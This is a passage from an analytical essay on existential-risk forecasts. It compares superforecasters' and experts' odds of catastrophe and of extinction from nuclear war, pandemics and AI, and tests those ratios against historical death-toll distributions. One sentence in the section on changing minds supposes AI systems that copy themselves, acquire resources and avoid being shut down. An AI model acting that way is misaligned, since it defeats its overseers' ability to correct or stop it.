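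By the experts' own estimates, then, the higher figure already applied. At 1.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic over 75 years would be about two in three. But an epidemic that just meets the threshold would kill roughly one person in 80,000, and a fivefold rise in its probability need not mean an equal rise in the probability of catastrophe or extinction. The ratio of small disasters to large ones will rise if AI mostly helps careless or unskilled people to cause small outbreaks, and fall if it mostly helps a few determined people to design something far worse than any natural disease.

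## Whether the ratio measures a real belief

Suppose three people forecast the risk from nuclear war and give these invented answers.

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Ben | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| Carla | 10% | 0.05% | 200 |

The median forecasts are 4 percent for catastrophe and 0.05 percent for extinction. Dividing the first by the second, as with the tournament's medians, gives a ratio of 80. But the 4 percent is Ben's and the 0.05 percent is Carla's. Ben expects half of catastrophes to end in extinction and Carla expects one in 200, so neither believes the figure is one in 80. The median of the forecasters' individual ratios is 100. Dividing the mean catastrophe forecast, 5 percent, by the mean extinction forecast, 0.69 percent, gives about 7.

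The median of the individual ratios, 100, shows what a typical forecaster thinks about survival. The ratio of the means is more useful to someone who has to act on the forecasts and considers all three people equally likely to be right. For that person, the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction is 0.69 / 5, or about 14 percent, and almost all of it comes from Ben's forecast. The ratio of the medians is not suited to either purpose, but one unusual person can't move it far. If Ben decided that every catastrophe would kill everyone and raised his extinction forecast from 2 percent to 4, the ratio of the medians would still be 80, while the ratio of the means would fall below 4.

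The choice between medians and means also makes a large difference to the tournament's results. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analyzed the individual extinction forecasts, pooling superforecasters and experts. His yearly figures correspond to a median of about 0.1 percent and a mean of about 1.5 percent for nuclear extinction by 2100. The highest forecast, about 50 percent, accounts for at least a fifth of that mean. The mean forecast of a nuclear catastrophe would have to be around 80 percent for the ratio of the means to reach the superforecasters' 54. No group's median was above 8 percent, so the mean is surely far lower, and even a mean of 15 percent would give a ratio of only 10.

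Ten of the 161 people who answered the nuclear question put the chance of extinction at zero, and eight of them were superforecasters. Anyone who gives zero to extinction and more than zero to catastrophe has an infinite ratio. Grilo left out the zeros on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and he supposes these people meant an astronomically low risk. The middle 90 percent of the nonzero forecasts ran from about 1 in 140,000 to 4 percent for nuclear weapons, and from about one in a million to 37 percent for AI.

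The institute's published confidence intervals look much narrower than this. For the superforecasters' total extinction risk, the upper end is about twice the lower end. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that these intervals are for a group's median forecast and do not reflect how uncertain each forecaster was.

Grilo did not pair each person's extinction forecast with their catastrophe forecast, and no published analysis seems to have done so. It is therefore unclear whether the typical superforecaster would agree that a nuclear catastrophe has about a 1 in 54 chance of killing everyone.

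### Very small probabilities

The institute also surveyed the public and found that asking in a new way could cut people's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of several hundred thousand. It first asked 912 college graduates, recruited through the survey website Prolific, for probabilities in percent. Their median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'.

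The researchers then surveyed the same group again and gave them ten examples of events with known probabilities. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a tossed coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance that a person dies from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. This time people answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

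The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered more. In another round, the researchers removed the examples with the lowest probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people then chose the lowest remaining number. They may have had no probability in mind and wanted only to say that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list.

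Examples can also make a guess more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. But she could reason from what she knew about allergies and storms, and there is no similar experience to draw on for human extinction.

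In the new format, people gave much lower probabilities for catastrophe as well as for extinction. The ratio between the two would not have changed if both had fallen by the same factor. But there is little reason to expect that, because people who are unsure how to express a small probability will have more trouble with the smaller of the two.

Some people rarely use numbers below 1 percent. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at perhaps 15 percent. If someone thinks a catastrophe has a 4 percent chance and extinction a 0.02 percent chance, but writes 1 percent for extinction because that already feels tiny, the ratio is 4 instead of 200.

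Other people treat anything sufficiently unlikely as impossible. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 4 percent and would, after careful thought, put extinction at 0.5 percent. If they write 0.001 percent to mean "no", the ratio between the two rises from 8 to 4,000. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, says that people usually ignore very unlikely events but overestimate their probability when asked to think about them.

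*The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation of rare events* reports laboratory experiments in which the same participants made choices as if rare events were less likely than they were, but overestimated their probability when asked to judge it. Rewarding accurate estimates reduced the effect. The tournament rewarded people for predicting what others would say about 2100, but not for the accuracy of their own forecasts. If the laboratory result carries over, the tournament's extinction forecasts may be too high and its ratios too low. It may not carry over, though, because the experiments used events that participants could watch happen.

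The definition of extinction could have a similar effect. In a comment on Morris's post, Grilo suggested that many forecasters were thinking of a population loss between 99 and 99.99 percent. A 99.99 percent loss today would leave about 830,000 people alive, 166 times the tournament's threshold for extinction, which was fewer than 5,000 survivors. The tournament didn't ask about any outcome between the death of a tenth of humanity and extinction, so its questions gave forecasters no reason to notice the difference.

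Nobody had tried the new format on superforecasters or experts when Karger gave the interview in 2024. One of the institute's employees expected it to affect them less than the public, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that an effect much smaller than the one on the public could still be enormous. If the new format cut the superforecasters' nuclear extinction forecast a thousandfold and didn't change their catastrophe forecast, the implied chance that a nuclear catastrophe ends in extinction would fall from 1 in 54 to 1 in 54,000.

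There is some evidence that the format of a question affects experts' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers about future progress in two ways. Some questions gave a probability and asked for the year by which an event would be that likely, and others gave a year and asked for the probability. The two formats are logically equivalent, but the researchers' answers differed between them on every forecasting question. Those questions were about dates, though, and none used probabilities close to one in a million.

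A simple remedy would be to ask for the conditional probability directly. A forecaster estimating how often a nuclear catastrophe would kill everyone would be choosing between numbers like 2 and 7 percent, which are easier to think about than 0.074 percent. Stan Pinsent, another commenter on Morris's post, proposed showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise those answers. Here, the organizers would tell a forecaster that her two answers imply one extinction for every 54 catastrophes, and ask whether she agrees.

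Grilo would rather break extinction into several steps and have people forecast each one, and guesses that this would give much lower estimates. It might, but small errors in each step would multiply. If there are five steps and a forecaster puts each probability a third too low, the final estimate will be almost eight times too low.

Despite these problems, the superforecasters' ranking of the hazards probably reflects a real belief, even if the size of each ratio depends partly on how people handle small numbers. They expected one in 560 catastrophic natural pandemics to kill everyone, but one in six AI catastrophes. If they had relied only on a vague sense that extinction is always much less likely than catastrophe, the ratios would have been more similar.

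### Who took part and who changed their mind

About 500 people applied to join the tournament as experts. Some had heard about it through the institute's own professional contacts, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert. Karger calls the result a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months forecasting disasters, and says they were younger on average than what people usually think of as experts.

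About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Its members look for the most effective ways to do good, and many consider preventing human extinction one of them. So when experts give a higher chance of extinction than superforecasters, the difference could come from their knowledge or from the views of the people around them.

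Membership in the movement alone does not easily explain the nuclear forecasts. Experts on other hazards were recruited the same way, and they expected one nuclear catastrophe in 42 to end in extinction, much closer to the superforecasters' one in 54 than to the nuclear experts' one in 15. Ord, who helped found the movement, put the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1 percent, whereas the nuclear experts put the risk of extinction alone at 0.55 percent. But the institute's announcement does not give the number of movement members in each group of experts.

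People who choose to attend a public event can give very different answers from members of a profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at an event at Harvard University about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. In a 2023 survey with a slightly different question, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but the people who came to the event were probably also unusually worried to begin with.

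During the tournament, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Karger thinks this is a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but not for the final medians, because those who stayed changed their forecasts little. A commenter on the announcement suspected that the experts were already a selected group when they joined. Most academics would find it odd to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world, so those who agreed may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

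The two groups moved a little closer together on AI. By the end, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 had fallen from 0.5 to 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' had fallen from 6 to 3 percent. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger warns that the experts may have been reacting to the news, and that the usual test of statistical significance assumes forecasts are independent, which these were not.

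Several participants blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten the details. The dozen people on his team mostly used anonymous usernames. Another participant wanted to set up calls because he had never seen a debate in written comments change anyone's mind. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found some excellent and thought others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

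In the later study, 22 people who were worried or skeptical about AI spent eight weeks reading, debating in writing and talking on video calls. This did little better at producing agreement. Karger concluded that by the end they understood each other's arguments, but they still disagreed.

The participants also estimated how their forecasts would change if certain events happened by 2030. Learning whether even the most informative of these events had happened would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of about 25. The skeptics, for example, said their forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent if independent evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they thought such a finding had only about a 1 percent chance.

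In the main tournament, people who gave high forecasts for one hazard tended to give high forecasts for the others. Karger attributes this to some people seeing the world as fragile and others seeing it as resilient. He would like to ask both groups how close the Cold War came to nuclear disaster. If people who see the world as fragile only expect more disasters, their probabilities of catastrophe and extinction could rise together without changing the ratio. If they also doubt that survivors could cope, the ratio would fall. A low ratio for nuclear war could therefore come from a general outlook that has little to do with nuclear war.

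### Accuracy on questions that have answers

Both groups underestimated AI progress most on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the probabilities each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
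| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both overestimated progress in some technologies, so neither group underestimated technology in general. Both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Both also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, with a median forecast of 32 times the true amount among superforecasters and 60 times among experts.

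The errors about AI are a reason to suspect that both groups underestimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, but it is less clear how the ratio should change. Faster progress makes an early disaster more likely, but it could also make an AI better able to reach survivors, which would raise the probability of extinction even more.

Across all the resolved questions, the median of everyone's forecasts was no more accurate than assuming that current trends would continue, and extinction has no past trend to extrapolate. People's accuracy on these questions was unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so it gives no reason to prefer the high estimates or the low ones.

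Participants who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put total extinction risk by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while the worst fifth put it at 7 percent. For experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. The paper suggests that the best predictors probably understood their opponents' arguments better.

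Most participants gave low estimates, so those who did may have predicted other people's estimates well just by assuming that everyone agreed with them, without understanding anyone's arguments. The superforecasters' median was 1 percent, so someone who believed 0.4 percent and assumed the superforecasters agreed would miss by 0.6 percentage points, while someone who believed 7 percent would miss by 6.

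Karger and his colleagues have tested whether predicting other people's views can make forecasts more accurate. They gave short-range questions to three groups of 500 members of the public. One group got no reward for accuracy, one earned money for being right, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the first. But these were questions on which superforecasters have a good record, and they have no record of forecasting extinction.

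When nobody knows the right answer, one can still check whether people give similar answers to similar questions and different answers to different ones, as Mellers, Baker and colleagues discuss in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017). The superforecasters pass the second test, since they gave very different ratios for different hazards. They seem to do less well on the first, because their forecasts for larger and smaller nuclear wars don't match, although those forecasts came from different groups of superforecasters.

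Experience could hardly settle whether the nuclear experts are right that about 7 percent of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction. If they are, humanity would still have a 5 percent chance of surviving more than 40 in a row, so it would take about that many to give good evidence against their figure. Also, anyone alive to count the catastrophes will find that none caused extinction, whatever the true figure is.

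### Doubts about the whole exercise

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) found no single best method and complained that people in the field often cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist. Karger describes a small example of this problem from the tournament. An expert based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that the book was just one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. They argued back and forth without making progress.

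Three months before the tournament began, its designers wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk. Forecasters improve by finding out where they went wrong, and here they would have to wait decades. It is also hard to find short-range questions whose answers help much in predicting the long run. The tournament had this second problem too, since people who disagreed strongly about extinction often agreed about what would happen in the next few years.

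*Probing the Improbable* (2008) raises a problem for any very low estimate, whoever makes it. A risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its main argument is correct, and the argument may contain a mistake. In full:

P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(argument right) × P(extinction | catastrophe, argument right) + P(argument wrong) × P(extinction | catastrophe, argument wrong)

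Suppose a forecaster has an argument that people on remote islands would survive any nuclear war, and she is 95 percent sure it is right. If it is right, she thinks only one catastrophe in 100,000 would kill everyone. If it is wrong, she would put the chance at 10 percent. Her overall estimate should be 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.1, which is about 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200. Almost all of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Someone who reports a ratio of 100,000 therefore needs to be almost certain of the argument behind it.

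A possible mistake in an argument matters only if disaster would be reasonably likely once the argument failed. If the argument about islands is wrong, a war that has already killed 800 million people might well kill everyone else. Critics object that the same reasoning applies to dropping a pencil, because nobody can completely rule out that it will destroy the world. But we would have no reason to expect a disaster even if our understanding of pencils were wrong.

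*Probing the Improbable* accepts that people can sometimes work with probabilities below one in a million, as running a lottery requires. But lottery operators know exactly how the draw works and can watch thousands of draws. For disasters, the paper recommends having other people repeat the calculations independently. If an estimate also gives probabilities for smaller, more common disasters, researchers can compare those with how often such disasters have happened.

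## What the ratio implies about how deaths are distributed

Several researchers have measured how much rarer wars and epidemics become as their death tolls rise. Extrapolating their results to the death of everyone gives a ratio of catastrophes to extinctions without requiring anyone to judge a very small probability. The simplest extrapolation gives a ratio between 3 and 5 for both wars and epidemics. The superforecasters' ratios were 54 for nuclear war and 560 for natural pandemics, so they expected a much smaller share of catastrophes to end in extinction than the historical pattern suggests.

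### Power laws

Death tolls vary far more than the heights of adults, which cluster around an average and never differ by a factor of ten. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives a median of 7,900 battle deaths for wars between states since 1823, and more than 16 million for the Second World War. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this pattern with a hypothetical population of Americans whose heights follow it but still average 1.7 meters. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

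Mathematicians call this pattern a power law. The chance that an event kills more than x people is

P(deaths > x) = k × x^(−a)

The constant k depends on how common such events are. The tail exponent, a, sets how fast they become rarer as the toll rises, and a small exponent means enormous events are fairly common. Dividing the chance of losing more than 10 percent of humanity by the chance of losing 100 percent cancels k and leaves 10^a. An exponent of 0.5 gives a ratio of about 3, 1 gives 10, and 1.73 gives 54.

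Because k cancels, the ratio does not depend on how often wars or epidemics start, which is useful because that rate is unstable. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold between 1600 and 1945, while a single curve described their severity. If better disease surveillance halved the number of epidemics of every size, it would halve the chances of both catastrophe and extinction, and the ratio would stay the same.

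An exponent of 1 is also the threshold below which most expected deaths come from the very largest events, because an event ten times as large is then less than ten times as rare. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, concludes that anyone willing to worry about ordinary wars should worry especially about extreme ones. The superforecasters' nuclear forecasts, by contrast, imply more expected deaths from catastrophes short of extinction than from extinction itself. Even if each of those smaller catastrophes killed only the minimum of 830 million people, they would account for about 33 million expected deaths by 2100, compared with about 6 million from extinction. For AI, the same assumption gives 15 million expected deaths from catastrophes short of extinction and 32 million from extinction.

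### Exponents from wars and epidemics

Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset tested the idea on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law was a plausible fit for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, but not for smaller ones. His exponent of 1.53 describes the frequency of wars of a given size. The exponent for wars above a given size is one lower, so a = 0.53.

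In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb used a longer and rougher record of 565 conflicts since AD 1, including civilian deaths. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), they applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The last column of the table is 10 raised to each exponent.

| Record | Events used in the fit | Tail exponent | Ratio if the pattern continued |
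|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 (Clauset) | 51 | 0.53 | 3.4 |
| Armed conflicts, AD 1–2015 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 331 | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 25 | 0.62 | 4.1 |
| Epidemics, 1600–1945 (Marani and colleagues) | 151 | 0.71 | 5.1 |

The superforecasters' ratios correspond to exponents of 2.75 for natural pathogens, 1.90 for engineered pathogens, 1.73 for nuclear weapons and 0.75 for AI. A higher exponent means a thinner tail, so the superforecasters expected the largest disease and nuclear events to be much rarer than the historical records imply. Only AI, which has no record of mass deaths, has a ratio close to the historical ones.

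The epidemic figures are less certain than they look in the table. Cirillo and Taleb's fit uses only 25 epidemics, so ratios from about 2 to 46 are compatible with their data. Marani and colleagues measured deaths per year as a share of world population, so their ratio of 5 is only a rough guide to total deaths. They avoided totals because a total cannot exceed the population, and they would have had to make assumptions about what happens near that limit.

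Researchers also dispute whether epidemic death tolls follow a power law at all. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal curve fits them just as well. Under a lognormal, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and the apparent tail exponent keeps rising as the tolls get larger. Corral's estimates rise in this way, from 0.34 for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above about 360,000 and more than 1 for the very largest.

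Corral's lognormal fits still give ratios well below the superforecasters'. Extended to today's population, the fit to all 72 epidemics implies a ratio of about 9, and the fit to those between 1485 and 2000 implies about 15. The fit to tolls expressed as shares of the world population at the time implies only about 4. Corral also shows that the list has gaps. It includes only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, and he easily found ten missing Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths.

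Theory gives some support for a low exponent. If each infected person infects one other on average, simple models of contagion give a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Corral suggests that large epidemics may end up near this rate of infection because people respond to mounting deaths until the disease only just sustains itself. But these models assume an unlimited population, so they can't show what would happen once few people were left.

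### Where the forecasts depart from the record

The tournament's forecasts for pathogens that kill 1 percent of humanity show where participants expected the pattern to change. Deaths increase tenfold from 1 to 10 percent and again from 10 to 100 percent, so under a single power law the probability would fall by the same factor each time.

| Forecast | Fall in probability from 1% to 10% | Exponent | Fall from 10% to extinction | Exponent |
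|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 3.6 | 0.56 | 560 | 2.75 |
| Natural pathogens, biosecurity experts | 9.6 | 0.98 | 85 | 1.93 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 5 | 0.70 | 80 | 1.90 |
| Engineered pathogens, biosecurity experts | 3.4 | 0.53 | 3 | 0.48 |

For death tolls up to a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' exponents are close to those from real epidemics. For larger tolls, they rise steeply. These exponents are based on medians and small differences in probability, and most participants probably didn't have a curve in mind.

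A thinner tail at the top is plausible, because civil wars have one. Clauset and colleagues studied how battle deaths changed from year to year in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Fighting was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier in the next year as to subside by the same factor. Large civil wars were an exception. They tended to subside slightly, which is enough to explain why so few of them become enormous. Wars between states showed no such tendency, although the data included only 22 of them. A nuclear war between great powers would be a war between states, so the pattern in civil wars offers little reassurance about how deadly it would become.

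The ratio also depends on whether a catastrophe is compared to a whole war or to a single attack. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* describes a theory that predicts a tail exponent of about 1.5 for the deadly events within a single conflict, and cites several studies that confirmed it. Extended to all of humanity, that exponent would give a ratio of 32, almost ten times the ratio for whole wars. A nuclear exchange that lasted an afternoon would resemble a single attack in some ways and a whole war in others. But the attacks in such data are far smaller than a nuclear war would be, so the higher ratio has even less historical support than the lower one.

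Other considerations suggest the tail could now be heavier than the historical record indicates. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not have affected anyone in Australia, but a war in the Middle East today could in principle spread worldwide. Hanson notes that the distribution of earthquake energy has an exponent of about 1, while the distribution of earthquake deaths has an exponent of 0.41. Large shocks seem to kill more people than their physical strength would suggest, perhaps because societies break down after them.

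### The limit at 100 percent

Extending any of these curves to extinction goes far beyond the data. The battle deaths of the Second World War equal 0.2 percent of the people alive today, so a catastrophe would require 50 times as many deaths and extinction 500 times as many. China's Three Kingdoms wars, the deadliest conflict relative to population on Cirillo and Taleb's list, killed 19 percent of humanity, but over almost a century.

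Epidemics come closer. In Cirillo and Taleb's table, the middle estimates are that the Black Death killed 35 percent of humanity over 22 years and that the Plague of Justinian killed 29 percent in 541 and 542. At 29 percent, the Plague of Justinian would clearly count as a catastrophe under the tournament's rules, but estimates of its deaths range from 25 to 100 million, and some historians think it killed far fewer. Even on the highest estimates, no event on either list killed more than about half of humanity, so the data provide no evidence about how the remaining half would die.

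A power law also has no upper limit, so anyone who extends the curve must decide how to treat events whose predicted death toll exceeds the population. The simplest choice is a hard limit, where any event strong enough to kill 8.3 billion people leaves no survivors. The ratio is then 10^a, as in the calculations so far. Hanson observes that this assumes people hardly differ in their ability to survive.

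He compares it with a softer limit:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Here T is the population, S is the number of people the event would kill if the population were unlimited, and D is the number it actually kills. Half of humanity dies if S equals T, and 90 percent dies if S is nine times T. With today's population, S would have to be about 1.7 million times T to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Once few people remain, halving their number requires doubling S. Hanson thinks this relationship could describe a world where people differ greatly in how well they can resist the event, because of distance, stored wealth, health or military strength.

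Cirillo and Taleb's method implies a limit between these two. They stretch the scale of deaths so that it runs to infinity as the toll approaches the whole population, then fit their power law to the stretched numbers. On that scale, each increase of 0.69 world populations halves the number of survivors, so a catastrophe that leaves only 5,000 people measures about 14 world populations. They chose the formula to make the mathematics work, not to describe how people survive. Corral objects to simply assuming how the curve falls near the limit, because the results depend heavily on that choice.

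The next table gives the ratio of catastrophes to extinctions under each limit, for a population of 8.3 billion and the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors.

| Tail exponent for wars | Hard limit | Cirillo and Taleb's limit | Hanson's soft limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (used by Hanson) | 2.6 | 7.5 | 870 |
| 0.53 (Clauset) | 3.4 | 14 | 6,300 |
| 0.63 (Cirillo and Taleb, adjusted for population) | 4.3 | 22 | 33,000 |

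The assumption about the last survivors matters far more than the exponent. The superforecasters' ratio of 54 is too high under the first two limits and much too low under the third. Hanson's estimates differ just as widely. He puts the annual chance of a war that kills everyone at roughly 1 in 1,000 with a hard limit, and the annual chance of a war that leaves fewer than 100 people at 1 in 500,000 with the soft limit. The superforecasters' nuclear extinction forecast is about 1 in 100,000 per year. The historical record therefore can't show that they were wrong to expect a thinner tail, but it doesn't independently support their ratio either.

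### Counting survivors instead of deaths

When 10 percent of humanity has died, about 7.5 billion people are alive. Getting from there to 5,000 means halving the population about 20.5 times. As an illustration, and not a model that anyone has tested, suppose that each halving has the same chance, q, of being followed by another. Then

q^20.5 = 1 / ratio

| Forecast | Ratio | Chance that each halving is followed by another |
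|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 560 | 73% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 54 | 82% |
| AI, superforecasters | 5.6 | 92% |
| Engineered pathogens, biosecurity experts | 3 | 95% |

A ratio of 54 looks large if we count deaths, because the probability falls 54-fold while the toll rises only tenfold, but small if we count survivors, whose number falls 1.5 million-fold. It implies that a nuclear catastrophe that has cut humanity to 100,000 people has, on average, an 82 percent chance of going on to cut it to 50,000. Someone who thinks the last 100,000 people would be the hardest to kill may find that too high.

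The superforecasters' figures for nuclear war and AI in the table differ by only ten percentage points at each halving. Over 20 halvings, that difference compounds, so a catastrophe that has begun is about ten times as likely to end in extinction if AI caused it than if nuclear war did.

In reality, the chance of each halving would hardly stay constant. A ratio of 54 also fits a war that, once it has killed a tenth of humanity, is certain to reduce the population to 160,000 and then has a 45 percent chance of causing each of the five remaining halvings. It fits just as well a war that usually stops early but is almost sure to kill everyone if it passes some point. These two kinds of war call for very different precautions, and we cannot tell them apart using only the two forecasts behind the ratio.

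Two sets of forecasts can look similar on one scale and different on the other. Metaculus users' nuclear forecasts had a ratio of 48 between a catastrophe and a 95 percent loss of population, close to the superforecasters' 54 for extinction. In terms of deaths, both imply a tail exponent of about 1.7. But going from a 10 percent loss to a 95 percent loss takes about four halvings of the surviving population, so the Metaculus ratio implies a 40 percent chance of each halving. If that chance held down to 5,000 survivors, one nuclear catastrophe in 180 million would end in extinction, compared with the superforecasters' one in 54. For AI, the Metaculus ratio of 1.8 implies an 87 percent chance of each halving, and extending it to extinction gives a ratio of about 19, more than three times the superforecasters'.

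Which scale is more useful depends on how a hazard kills. If a hazard made the air unbreathable everywhere, one strong enough to kill 99 percent of people would need to be only slightly stronger to kill the rest, so the later halvings would add little protection. If a hazard has to reach scattered groups one by one, each halving leaves survivors who are more remote, better supplied or more resistant than those who died.

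## Why a pandemic that kills a tenth might not kill everyone

An infectious disease spreads from one group to the next, so the last survivors of a pandemic should be much harder to kill than its early victims. To cause human extinction on its own, a disease would have to reach every isolated group, kill nearly everyone it infected, and keep spreading while people became scarce and avoided each other. A pandemic could do none of these things and still kill a tenth of humanity. That may be why the superforecasters expected only one catastrophic natural pandemic in 560 to kill everyone.

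With 8.3 billion people alive, the tournament's definition of extinction allows about one survivor for every 1.7 million people. Survivors count whether they avoid the disease or recover from it.

| Share of people infected | Share of infected people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 7.5 billion |
| 95% | 90% | 1.2 billion |
| 99% | 99% | 165 million |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 1.7 million |

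The disease in the first row would kill barely enough people to count as a catastrophe. The disease in the last row would be far worse than anything in history, but it would still leave more than 300 times as many survivors as the definition of extinction allows.

These figures leave out people who die of hunger or violence after a pandemic kills too many farmers, doctors and engineers. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks disease combined with other causes may be a more plausible route to extinction than disease alone.

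### Reach, lethality and continued spread

The 1918 influenza reached virtually every human community, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). American Samoa was one of the few places that escaped. Its governor kept ships from landing passengers, and nobody there died of the disease. In neighboring Western Samoa, where a ship from New Zealand had landed sick passengers, influenza killed about a fifth of the population. American Samoa had about 8,000 inhabitants, enough to keep humanity above the tournament's extinction threshold even if everyone else on Earth had died.

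In Alaska, the 1918 influenza killed 72 of the 80 people in the village of Brevig Mission, while some villages that posted guards on the trails had no cases. A century later, Tonga, Kiribati and Tuvalu, which together have more than 200,000 people, closed their borders against COVID-19 and had no community spread until 2022.

All these places had warning, though, and most still received supplies from outside. Aircraft now link islands that took weeks to reach in 1918. If the rest of the world were dying, an isolated community would have to feed itself and keep strangers away for as long as the disease survived elsewhere. But the more people the disease killed, the fewer would be left to carry it to the remaining communities.

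History offers fewer examples of diseases that came close to the lethality extinction would require. Smallpox killed roughly 30 percent of the people it infected, and the 1918 influenza killed a much smaller share. The closest example is the collapse of native populations in the Americas after 1492. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite losses in what is now the northeastern United States of 86 percent among the Massachusett, 95 percent among the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98 percent among the Western Abenaki. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the loss in Mexico during the sixteenth century at about 80 percent.

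Several new diseases contributed to these losses. They arrived over generations, often together, among people who had no immunity to any of them. Conquest, forced labor, hunger and flight killed many more people and left the sick without anyone to nurse them. The figures therefore show how far disease and conquest together can reduce a population, and they overstate what one outbreak could do in a few years. Even a 98 percent loss worldwide would leave 166 million people.

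Some people might also have a rare inherited resistance. If one person in a million did, about 8,300 would survive a disease that infected everyone and killed all the rest. But they would be scattered across the planet and might never find one another.

To kill everyone, the disease would also have to keep spreading. An epidemic grows only while each infected person infects more than one other on average. In the standard textbook model, where everyone mixes evenly, a disease whose early cases each infect two people dies out with about 20 percent of the population never infected. If early cases each infect three, about 6 percent escape infection. Real populations do not mix evenly, and people change their behavior when those around them start dying. Thorstad, a philosopher who has written a long series of criticisms of high risk estimates, cites an estimate that simple restrictions in Wuhan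 and the surrounding province may have cut COVID-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020 (*Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, 2023).

A far deadlier disease would frighten people more, but someone would still have to run the water supply and deliver food. Nobody knows how well essential workers could avoid infection for a year or more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest testing this cheaply by paying people to avoid catching influenza for a year while they keep power or sanitation running.

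They also describe how evolution may protect people. Killing its hosts often makes a pathogen spread less well, so natural selection could work against the most lethal strains. This is only a tendency, and it gives little reason to expect protection in the first months of an outbreak, before selection has had time to act.

This evidence is harder to use for estimating the ratio because a pandemic that has killed 830 million people has already got past hospitals, vaccines and border controls in much of the world. It is therefore likely to be more dangerous than a typical pandemic, and the defenses that stop most outbreaks are less likely to stop it.

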